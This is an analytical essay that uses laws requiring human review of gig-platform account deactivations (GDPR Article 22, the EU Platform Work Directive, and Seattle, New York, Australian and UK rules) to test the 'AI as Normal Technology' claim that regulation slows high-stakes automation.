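# Human Review Rules in Gig Work as Evidence that Institutions Slow High-Stakes AI

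## What the normal-technology view claims and how platform work can test it

Human review rules in gig work are laws that require a person to make or re-examine certain decisions about workers that a company's software could otherwise make alone. The companies are platforms such as Uber, Deliveroo and Glovo, which assign paid tasks to workers through an app. Workers have most reason to fear deactivation, in which the platform closes a worker's account, temporarily or permanently, and cuts off their income from it. Lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere have responded with human review rules.

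These rules also bear on a wider dispute about how fast AI will spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research center at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, over decades, as electricity did, and will stay under the control of people and institutions. Part of their argument is that safety concerns and law hold back AI where mistakes do the most harm. Gig platforms are a good place to check this, because software there can already take away a person's livelihood and lawmakers have told the platforms to involve a human. If law restrains high-stakes automation, platform work should offer some evidence that it has delayed a practice, ended it or changed individual decisions.

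### From a fraud flag to lost income

A ride-hailing platform manages its drivers with software instead of a supervisor who knows them. The software offers each trip to a driver, sets the fare, tracks the phone's location, collects passengers' ratings and compares the results with other drivers' records. Researchers call this algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate or discipline work. It lets a small staff run a very large workforce because nobody has to look at most of the workers most of the time.

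Nadia, an invented driver, works full time in a leased car. The platform treats her as self-employed, so she has no manager to call and no dismissal procedure to rely on. One Thursday, three passengers in a row cancel after she has arrived, because roadworks have closed the street where the app places the pick-up point and they give up looking for her. Each time, the platform pays her a small cancellation fee. Drivers who cheat by accepting a trip and avoiding the passenger to collect the fee leave much the same record. The fraud software turns the pattern into a score, which passes a threshold that somebody at the company set months earlier, and suspends her account without anyone looking at her week. The app shows her a notice about "irregular activity" and a link to a help page, with no mention of the street or the fees.

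From then on she earns nothing on the platform but still has to pay the lease on the car. She writes to support. A contractor with a long queue of messages opens a screen that shows the score and the type of fraud, but nothing about roadworks, and sends her a standard reply. Eight days later the platform makes the closure permanent. If Nadia was clearing €900 a week, the suspension alone has cost her a little over €1,000. She can't transfer her ratings and trip history to a rival app, so she starts there without a record.

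A lawmaker who wants a human in this story has to choose where to put one. A rule of prior human decision forbids the suspension until a person has examined the flag and decided what to do. A rule of human review lets the software suspend Nadia at once, and gives her the right to have a person re-examine the case afterwards, usually at her request. (A law can also mix them, say by allowing software to suspend an account but requiring a person to close it for good.)

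The choice between the two rules determines who is harmed by delay. When a prior human decision is required, Nadia keeps driving while her file waits, so a slow office costs the platform money and, if the flag was right, harms the people she is cheating. Under human review, Nadia loses income while she waits. A prior human decision also protects every driver the software flags, including those who would never have complained, whereas review on request reaches only the drivers who know about it and have the patience to use it. Only the requirement of a prior human decision forbids full automation, since human review leaves the automatic system running and corrects some of its decisions.

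### The argument about high-stakes uses

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay depends on distinguishing four things that people often call "AI progress". Invention yields new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision of one person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the broader social process by which use grows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods to advance fastest and diffusion to be slowest, because organizations, habits and laws have to change first.

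For high-stakes uses, *AI as Normal Technology* starts from a collection of about 50 applications compiled for an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*. In these applications, machine learning predicts what an individual will do so that an institution can make a decision about that person. Examples include predicting crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of the applications used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and the collection included no use of transformers, the design behind today's language models. *AI as Normal Technology* concludes that use trails invention by decades in these fields.

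On the normal-technology view, safety is a major reason AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work. The more complex and less intelligible a model is, the harder it is to foresee in testing how it will fail in use. Proponents give the example of a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized.

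Narayanan and Kapoor hold that consequential tasks already have very strong safety-related speed limits, and that these limits are "often enforced through regulation", such as the supervision of medical devices in the United States and the EU's AI Act. They therefore predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in these tasks. They add that where new consequential uses appear, "we can and must regulate them."

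The claim that law causes the slowness needs testing, because a collection of 50 applications can show a lag without showing what caused it. An agency may keep using regression because it is cheap, because the staff understand it, or because buying anything new takes years. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more empirical work on the reasons for the lag. Platform work can provide some of that evidence, since a platform has the engineers, the data and the motive to automate quickly. If something slowed such a company down, law is a more plausible cause than it would be in a county court.

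Deactivation has the high stakes that the argument concerns, but it may not involve advanced technology. Narayanan and Kapoor measure the lag partly by how advanced the methods are, and the software that suspended Nadia may have been just a counter with a threshold. A defender of the essay could say that this supports their claim, since even a technology company used old tools for a consequential decision. But a crude rule that suspends a driver without human review is still full automation, so this reply defends the claim about methods by giving up the claim that people and institutions stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that they have seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. Deactivation is an obvious candidate for a counterexample if simple software counts as AI.

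A poor result would also be hard to explain away. The essay acknowledges that regulators were slow to respond to social media, and says this was partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a product. Nadia's harm is easy to trace because the platform's own log records the minute it happened.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

In later essays, Narayanan and Kapoor still count regulation among the things that slow AI down, but describe it as something people can remove, and sometimes should. Their September 2025 guide to the original essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, emphasizes deployment, the stage when benefits and harms appear and institutions have the most influence. Their example is medicine, where malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation overlap, so that doctors can use AI more and more without handing their decisions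 over to it. Liability and professional codes make someone answerable for the result, but none of these guardrails requires a human to approve each output.

The guide also separates its economic argument from its safety argument. The economic argument is that better models do not remove the barriers to diffusion, and the safety argument is that people can control AI without first making it share their aims. A reader may accept one and doubt the other. Review laws are relevant to both because they are a barrier to diffusion if they slow automation and a means of control if they correct it.

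In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan again count the need to navigate regulation among the speed limits between a new capability and its economic effect. They favor ordinary lawmaking over emergency-style restrictions on AI companies, but admit that "we are not great at normal policymaking." They have the US federal government in mind, with its many veto points and creeping proceduralism, but the admission matters here too because regulation can act as a speed limit only if someone can enforce it.

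*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan's keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul two months later, goes further. He said that regulation often prohibits productive uses of today's AI outright, in many cases for good reasons, and that it will have to change before adoption can proceed. He also offered a rule of thumb that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and running automatically. A platform's fraud software does one narrow job, so under this rule it can be both automatic and high-stakes. The rule therefore gives no reason to expect that platforms would have been slow to automate deactivation, and if anything did slow them, it must have come from outside the technology.

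In the same talk, Narayanan called a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned with human aims. Nadia does not live in that future, because people own and run the platforms. But software cut off her work before any person had considered the decision. Narayanan's remedy for the larger danger is policy and politics, which he expects to be hard, and Nadia's case tests that same remedy.

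The passage most awkward for the normal-technology view is in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). The paper describes three bottlenecks between AI's abilities and cheaper justice, one of which is the wish for human involvement. In the version published in AI as Normal Technology, they note that this bottleneck would not apply if people gave up oversight. They think people should keep it, but they label that a normative position, not an empirical claim. They also remark that Uber and Airbnb succeeded partly by accepting fines and growing quickly, until lawmakers had little choice but to legalize what they were doing. The remark is about how those companies entered their markets, not about deactivation. But it describes one of the largest platforms outlasting a legal restraint, while Kapoor and Narayanan's normal-technology view holds that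 such restraints last.

### Human approval and the rubber stamp

A passage in the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay complicates any test that uses review laws. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss "human-in-the-loop" control, where a person must review and approve every decision the AI makes. They argue that checking everything by hand loses much of the benefit of automation, so in most scenarios either the human ends up approving decisions without properly reviewing them or a less safe competitor wins. They call this an extreme form of oversight and prefer others, especially auditing and monitoring. Auditors check how well a system meets its stated goals, either before launch or periodically. Monitoring tracks a system while it runs and brings in a person when it behaves unexpectedly.

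In its policy advice, "AI as Normal Technology" argues that a law that sorts decisions into only fully automated and not fully automated discourages companies from trying better kinds of oversight, because a carefully monitored system may face the same legal requirements as one that nobody watches. European data protection law draws roughly this line.

Suppose an inspector finds that a platform's reviewers approve 99 of every 100 flags, spending a few seconds on each. This is rubber-stamping, meaning formal human approval that does not examine the case and almost never changes the outcome. The finding would confirm what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted about human approval. It would also make review mandates weaker evidence for their claim about regulation, since a mandate that adds one click per case does not slow the use of AI. A defender of the view cannot cite the mandates as evidence that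 regulation slows AI and also count their ineffectiveness as a successful prediction. The defender could reasonably cite other kinds of law instead, such as liability, licensing or compulsory audits, but would need separate evidence that those laws slow AI.

How much an empty procedure would count against the normal-technology view depends on which rule produced it. A rule that binds every platform in a country removes much of the threat from less safe rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about other industries, where races to the bottom ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. The remaining risk is that human oversight becomes a rubber stamp, which they expect because checking everything is expensive. That reasoning applies to rules that require a human decision beforehand, but much less to rules that require human review afterward. When Nadia appeals,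 she asks for a person to examine one disputed case while the software handles the rest. This is close to the monitoring they recommend, except that the worker raises the alarm. Empty prior approvals are therefore roughly what the essay would lead one to expect, while empty reviews would be harder for it to explain.

### Four questions for the evidence

Evidence about platforms includes statutes, judgments, fines, appeal counts, surveys and studies of reviewers, and it is easy to give the wrong parts too much weight. For each piece of evidence, we can ask whether the law delayed the automation, whether it ended a practice, whether it changed individual decisions, and whether the effect lasted after the platform responded.

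The view makes a claim about speed, so delay is the most direct test of it, and showing delay requires a comparison. It would count strongly for the view if a platform automated deactivation later in countries that require a prior human decision than in countries that do not, or if it shelved a tool on its lawyers' advice. It would count against the view if platforms switched on automatic suspensions everywhere at about the same time, and the rules or their enforcement came afterwards. Slowness with some other cause, such as unreliable software, would support the general forecast of gradual spread but would not show that regulation had caused the delay.

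A law that comes too late to delay a practice can still end it. Evidence of this would be a change that covers every worker under the rule, such as the platform withdrawing a fraud tool or requiring someone with time and authority to review the file before an account is closed. Such a change would support a weaker version of the normal-technology view, in which institutions restrain automation after it has already harmed people. A judgment that restores a few drivers' accounts but leaves the software running as before would count against the view, even if the judgment is strongly worded.

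Changes to individual decisions are the easiest effect of review to count, but they are also the easiest to misread. The usual measure is the reversal rate, the share of appealed deactivations that reviewers overturn. If a platform deactivates 1,000 drivers, 100 appeal and reviewers reinstate 40, the reversal rate is 40 percent, but review has changed only 4 percent of the deactivations. A high rate is evidence both that people can correct the software and that the software was wrong about many drivers before anyone checked. A low rate may mean that the software's flags were accurate or that reviewers approved them without proper scrutiny, and distinguishing the two requires evidence of what reviewers looked at. Frequent, well-founded reversals would support the normal-technology view's claim that people stay in control, but would provide little support for its claim about speed, because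 a platform can reverse thousands of decisions a year and still have automated as fast as its engineers could manage.

A company that must put a human name on every deactivation can hire someone to approve them without real review, or it can leave the account open and offer the driver fewer trips. The remark about Uber and Airbnb is one reason to expect such moves. Paul Ohm, a law scholar, gives another in his sympathetic review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026. He objects that they say too little about how AI reinforces the power of companies that already have too much of it. In gig work, the company that must comply with a review rule also writes the software, employs or hires the reviewers and holds the records. A rule's effect supports the normal-technology view if it lasts after the platform has had time to redesign its system around the rule. If drivers end up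 losing the same work in a way the rule does not cover, that is evidence against the view. Because redesign takes time, good results in the first year of a new law are only provisional support.

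## What the human review laws require and where they are in force

European law restricted decisions made entirely by computer before ride-hailing apps existed. France limited them in a 1978 statute, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a similar protection across the union. Uber started in 2009, so any platform that automated deactivation in Europe did so when a restriction was already law. Europe is therefore a fair place to look for evidence that such rules delay automation. The current restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. A stricter EU law now covers platform work, but most member states have yet to put it into national law. Lawmakers elsewhere have chosen quite different rules.

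### GDPR Article 22, element by element

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" when the consequences for them are legal or similarly significant. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads this right as a prohibition, so a company can violate it even if the person never objects. That helps drivers, because few of them would know there was anything to object to.

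The rules apply only if there is a decision. Suspending Nadia's account is clearly a decision. It is less clear whether the fraud score that preceded the suspension counts as one, or an unannounced cut in the number of trips the app offers her, since there may be no single moment when anything was decided.

The word "solely" in Article 22 has caused the most trouble. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an employee's involvement counts only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. They rejected the literal reading, which would let a platform avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the decision with a single click. Suppose the contractor who answered Nadia's message had instead approved her suspension beforehand, looking at the same screen with its score and fraud type. Under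 the guidelines, the decision would probably still count as solely automated, even though a human took part. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the platform holds the records of what the contractor looked at and for how long.

Article 22 also requires that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Permanently closing an account ends a contract, which is a legal effect. Nadia's eight-day suspension seems to have a similarly significant effect, but a ten-minute block during an identity check probably doesn't. Article 22 sets no threshold in hours or euros, so Amsterdam courts have had to work one out when deciding drivers' lawsuits.

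A solely automated decision with serious effects is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. A platform's best argument is that its contracts with drivers make automation necessary, because with so many drivers and trips, only software can catch fraud in time. Under the narrow reading of "necessary" in the 2018 guidelines, this argument fails if a less intrusive method would work. Consent is a weaker argument. In the preamble to its 2024 directive on platform work, the European Union notes that app workers often cannot refuse without harming their position, and concludes that platforms should not rely on their consent to process their data.

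A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still offer safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore requires a prior human decision by default, but only human review when one of these exceptions applies.

### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

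The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their legal protection, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency, which could, wouldn't have to. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan.

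The ruling makes it riskier for a platform to put a token human between the fraud software and the suspension. If staff nearly always follow the score, a driver can argue that the software made the decision when it produced the score. But applying the ruling to gig work raises two difficulties. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organizations, whereas a platform often calculates the score and acts on it itself, so the gap that worried the judges is less obvious. The court also gave no figure for how much reliance is too much, and a high approval rate alone would not show whether reviewers had examined the files.

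### The EU directive on platform work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, avoids much of this argument because its main duties do not depend on the word "solely". Its chapter on algorithmic management covers systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people who work through a platform, including decisions about pay, job offers, working time and account suspensions. It therefore covers a fraud score even when a careful employee makes the final decision. It also applies however simple the software is, even to a counter with a threshold.

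Most of the directive's rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees, so Nadia would not have to prove that she is really an employee for them to cover her. The directive also makes it easier for app workers to claim employee status.

Its strictest rule, in Article 10, is that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". A person must therefore decide before the action takes effect, and the article has no exception for suspected fraud, consent or contractual necessity. A platform can still suspend a driver at three in the morning after a report of assault, but only if someone is on duty to decide. The preamble counts limits on a person's access to work assignments as a restriction, which would help a driver whose account stays open but who gets few or no trips. However,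 a preamble only guides interpretation and creates no duties.

Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee and evaluate their automated systems. These people need competence, training and the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. The directive sets similar requirements for the contact person who explains a decision to a worker, but it requires only that the person who suspends an account be human. A court might well extend the other requirements to that person, on the ground that someone with no power to refuse has not decided anything. Until a court does, platforms can argue from the text that they may use low-paid, hurried approvers.

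Article 11 requires the platform to give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect and to name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. The worker or a representative can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. The article is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on reviews puts the duty on the platform and does not specify that a person must carry them out. Human review is still the natural reading given the heading, and the European Commission also describes it that way, but national lawmakers would do well to make it explicit.

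Article 11 does not require the platform to reopen the account during the review. At €900 a week, Nadia could lose €1,800 even if the platform replies within the two-week deadline.

Even if she proves the platform wrong, it might not have to correct the decision. That duty arises only when the decision infringes the worker's rights, and the preamble gives labor rights, non-discrimination and data protection as examples. A fraud finding based on a misread street closure is a mistake, but it may not infringe a right. She could argue that it does, because data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. If the decision infringes her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Read literally, this deadline can pass before the platform has to answer a review request. A driver who requests a review on day ten could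 receive an on-time reply on day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

Article 11 also excludes "business users", defined in a 2019 EU regulation as people who offer goods or services to consumers through online marketplaces in a professional capacity. That regulation has its own rules on giving them reasons and handling their complaints. Some self-employed app workers will be business users. Ride-hailing drivers may not be, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber's service was essentially transport and did more than connect drivers with passengers online. The exclusion applies only to Article 11, so a human must still make any decision to suspend a business user.

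Other duties concern the system as a whole. Platforms must tell workers which main parameters their software uses and how much each one counts. At least every two years, they must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions have affected people. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or infringements of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent more of them, which can mean changing the system or switching it off. Platforms may not use these systems at all for some purposes, such as processing data on workers' emotional state or predicting whether they will join a union, even if a human makes the final decision. These provisions are much closer to the auditing and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor favor than to the case-by-case approval they distrust. If the directive's effects come mainly from these provisions, a defender of the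 normal-technology view could fairly cite them as support.

Member states must also prohibit platforms from dismissing workers for using their rights under the directive. If a worker shows facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Courts can order platforms to disclose evidence, including confidential information. Data protection authorities enforce the chapter on algorithms and can fine platforms up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

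### Four countries on time

An EU regulation such as the GDPR applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own laws, a step called transposition. The deadline for transposing the Platform Work Directive was 2 December 2026.

*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), a report for the news site EUobserver, counted four of 27 states on time. Haász (2026), relaying that count for the Hungarian site 444, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Two days earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch had listed three in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, the same countries without Lithuania.

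The other 23 are at different stages. According to Haász, about ten had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already put parts of the directive into law. Malta and Cyprus had existing laws on the employment status of platform workers, which is a separate matter from who may suspend an account. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published even a draft. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, called on the government to present a bill before the deadline, according to Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026). France's labor minister had said in advance that the country would be late. A French government mission did not deliver its 30 recommendations on how to transpose the directive until 2 November, according to MindLounge's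 *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026).

If a country misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law, people can sometimes rely on the directive directly against the state, but the Court of Justice does not let them do so against a private company. So if a platform's software suspends Nadia, a driver in Berlin, this week, she can't win simply by pointing to the directive's rule that a human must decide. She can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, though that raises the dispute over whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. She can also ask a German court to interpret existing German law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and in some circumstances she could sue the German state for damages. In Tallinn or Milan, she should be able to rely on the new rule itself, if the national law implements it faithfully.

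The European Commission can take late states to court, and the fines can be large. Simet and Bacciarelli point to the €34 million Germany had to pay for transposing a whistleblower directive late. But taxpayers pay these fines, and they put no pressure on the platforms, which gain time from the delay. On deadline day the Commission asked governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

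Stawiska reports that unions, besides being concerned about speed, warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labor laws. The directive bars states from using it as grounds for reducing workers' existing protection, but someone would have to bring a case to enforce that.

The missed deadline counts against the normal-technology view because the 23 late states suggest that the weakness in ordinary policymaking that Kapoor and Narayanan admitted is not confined to Washington. But the delay could also produce evidence for the view, because laws that take effect at different times allow a comparison. If platforms change how they suspend drivers in Estonia and Italy in 2027 but not in Germany, the law is the most likely reason. That would be evidence that the directive ended a practice, but not that it delayed one, since software was suspending drivers years before the deadline. Evidence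 of delay in Europe has to come from the older data protection rules.

### Rules outside the EU

American cities have focused more on the reasons and procedure for deactivating a worker than on who makes the decision. Seattle passed its ordinance in August 2023, and it took effect in January 2025. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards explains in *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* that companies must have deactivation policies reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. They must give notice before most deactivations, and must let the worker see the records behind the decision. A worker has 90 days to challenge a deactivation inside the company, and can sue after the company's first response or 14 days after making the challenge.

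Seattle's ordinance would not help Nadia. It covers companies with at least 250 app-based workers worldwide, such as Uber Eats and Instacart, but The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* notes that it excludes Uber's ride-hailing business, which state law governs. Until 31 May 2027, the city can investigate only whether a company gave notice and followed the required steps, not whether it had a permissible reason for the deactivation. Until then, a company that follows every step but deactivates someone for an impermissible reason risks only a private lawsuit.

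Uber and Instacart sued in 2024 to stop the ordinance, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by forcing them to speak and that it was too vague. In March 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a lower court's refusal to block it. The judges held that the ordinance regulates conduct, specifically the unwarranted deactivation of accounts, and that an ordinary person can understand which grounds for deactivation relate to safety and efficiency, according to the city's announcement, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (Seattle Office of Labor Standards).

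New York City tried to go further with Local Law 52 of 2026, which the city council enacted over a mayor's veto. The law would stop large ride-hailing companies from removing drivers without "just cause" or a "bona fide economic reason". Insurance Journal (2026) lists exceptions for account sharing, fraud and egregious misconduct such as violence or sexual harassment. The law would generally require 14 days' notice and let drivers appeal to a city agency. Quartz (2026) reports that thousands of drivers deactivated since 2019 could also seek reinstatement.

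Uber and Lyft sued in June, and on 21 July, a week before the law was due to take effect, federal judge Gregory Woods blocked the city from enforcing it while the case continues. He based the ruling on the clause of the US Constitution that limits laws impairing existing contracts, rather than on Uber's complaints about free speech and due process. Woods found the companies likely to show that the law severely impairs their contracts with drivers, and that it "protects a narrow class of drivers" without advancing the broader public interest that could justify this (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law*, 2026). *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (Mealey's, 2026) also describes the impairment of contracts as central to the decision.

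Under this reasoning, a council that limits its law to one industry, perhaps out of caution, makes it easier for a company to argue that the law serves a narrow group. The order is preliminary, however, and Law360 reported in *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* that unions and workers' groups have asked the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, to lift it. The Seattle and New York courts ruled on different constitutional objections, so their decisions do not contradict each other.

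The companies also make a serious argument about safety. Lyft welcomed the New York order as recognizing "serious safety concerns", and Uber's spokesman said that driver fairness and rider safety must go together. Passengers bear the risk if a dangerous driver stays on the road during a notice period. The exceptions in Local Law 52 reduce part of that risk, but a company may see a worrying pattern of complaints well before it has proof of misconduct. A rule like the EU's handles this better because it allows a person to suspend the driver at once on the evidence available.

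In November 2026, Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued New York again, this time over a law that would make them more transparent when they remove workers (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*). Whatever their merits, the lawsuits are some evidence that these laws would constrain the platforms, since companies seldom go to court over rules they expect to cost them nothing. But the expensive parts may well be reinstatement and liability rather than a human reviewer's time.

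In Australia, the human review happens outside the company. Workers who have used a platform regularly for at least six months and earn less than a set cap have 21 days to ask the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, to rule that a deactivation was unfair. The tribunal can order the platform to reactivate them and make up lost pay. Under a government code, platforms should warn workers and give them a chance to reply before deactivating them. The first workers became eligible in February 2025. An outside tribunal avoids a weakness common to the European rules, which is that the reviewer works for the company under review. But a tribunal case takes longer than calling the company's support line, and the software can keep deactivating people in the meantime.

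Britain kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies may generally make significant decisions by software alone, as long as they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts into law the regulators' position that a human rubber stamp is not enough. For a driver in London, the change means that a human can review a significant decision afterward, where previously a human had to make it by default. This is a clear example of what Narayanan described in his Seoul talk, a government relaxing a rule so that adoption can proceed.

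In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted its first convention on platform work. The draft that governments negotiated in 2025 provided for a written explanation of automated decisions and human review of those that suspend or deactivate a worker. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify this one, arguing that it would set a global minimum standard.

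| Law | Trigger | Human role | Time limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Prior human decision by default; human intervention on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Normally one month to answer a request | In force since May 2018 |
| EU directive, Article 10 | Restricting, suspending or terminating an account or contract | A human takes the decision | Before the decision takes effect | Four of 27 states transposed on time |
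| EU directive, Article 11 | Significant decision that software took or supported | Contact person; review on request | Reasons by the day a suspension takes effect; reply to a review request in two weeks | Same as Article 10 |
| Seattle ordinance | Deactivation by a large delivery or task app | Company handles the challenge; a court can follow | 90 days to challenge; lawsuit possible 14 days later | In force; city enforces procedure only until 31 May 2027 |
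| New York City Local Law 52 | Deactivation of a ride-hailing driver | Company must show cause; city agency hears appeals | 14 days' notice in most cases | Blocked in July 2026; appeal pending |
| Australian unfair deactivation rules | Deactivation after six months of regular work | Independent tribunal rules on fairness | 21 days to apply | In force; first workers eligible in February 2025 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Human intervention on request | Normally one month to answer a request | In force since February 2026 |
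| ILO convention | Automated decision that suspends or deactivates a worker (2025 draft) | Human review (2025 draft) | Without undue delay (2025 draft) | Adopted in June 2026; binds only states that ratify it |

### Two changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two sets of amendments under the name "Digital Omnibus". People often confuse the two. One changes the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and is now in force. The other would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

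The AI Act treats AI systems that hire workers, allocate their tasks or monitor and evaluate them as high-risk. Companies that build such systems must design them so that people can oversee them, and companies that use them must assign that oversight to staff with the necessary competence and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. MindLounge reports that the amendment, published nine days earlier on 24 July, delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

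Narayanan and Kapoor cite the AI Act as a limit on how fast AI is adopted, but its high-risk duties for platform work have not yet taken effect, so they can have slowed automation only if companies changed their plans in anticipation. The duties may also miss some of the software that matters most to drivers, because the act covers AI systems, and a simple counter with a fixed threshold may not qualify as one. The postponement of these duties does not change the GDPR or the Platform Work Directive.

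The GDPR proposal would change what the law allows by turning Article 22 from a right not to face solely automated decisions into a list of situations in which companies may make them. The list would keep the existing grounds of contract, legal authorization and consent, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Supporters can argue that this fixes a real defect, because a human could make almost any decision given enough time, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would almost never apply. But the new wording could let the exception cover most of the decisions that the rule now restricts. A platform could cite its contract with Nadia, suspend her automatically and offer human review afterward, much as British law now permits.

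The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law, and MindLounge still described Article 22 in its original form on 2 December 2026. If the proposal passes, its effect on drivers will depend heavily on where they work. In countries that have transposed the Platform Work Directive, a human would still have to make any decision to suspend an account, because that duty does not depend on Article 22. In countries that have not transposed it, Article 22 is the main legal obstacle to fully automatic suspension, and the proposal would weaken it.

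## Court rulings on drivers dismissed by software

The best-known lawsuits over automated dismissal were filed in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, brought them with Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. The drivers said Uber's software had wrongly dismissed them for fraud, and they relied on Article 22 of the GDPR.

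### Two opposite rulings in early 2021

On 24 February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had dismissed six drivers, five British and one Dutch, by solely automated decisions, and gave the company a week to reinstate them. Zwenneblog (2022) reproduces the wording of the declaration in Dutch. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, Uber faced a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000, and had to pay the drivers just under €99,000 in total. Split equally, that would be about €16,500 each, or roughly 18 weeks of Nadia's earnings.

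Uber had not appeared in court, so the judges ruled by default. The ruling became public only on 14 April. Uber said it had learned of the case the week before, while the union's lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that bailiffs had served the summons and the judgment at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. TaxiPoint's *Uber respond to ADCU Dutch court ruling* (2021) reported that Uber would apply to have the judgment set aside, arguing that nobody had served it on a board member in person. It is unclear how that application ended or whether the six drivers got their accounts back.

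One of them, Abdifatah Abdalla, lost his Uber account after the app detected two sign-in attempts from different locations and Uber accused him of sharing the account. A month later Transport for London, which licenses the city's private hire drivers, revoked his licence, so he could not drive for rival apps either. On 12 April 2021 a magistrates' court ordered the regulator to give the licence back, finding that "no investigation has taken place" and criticizing the regulator's willingness to accept Uber's evidence. Transport for London replied that it always asks for the evidence behind a dismissal and reviews it. If the magistrates were right, a public authority with its own staff had acted on Uber's accusation without checking it.

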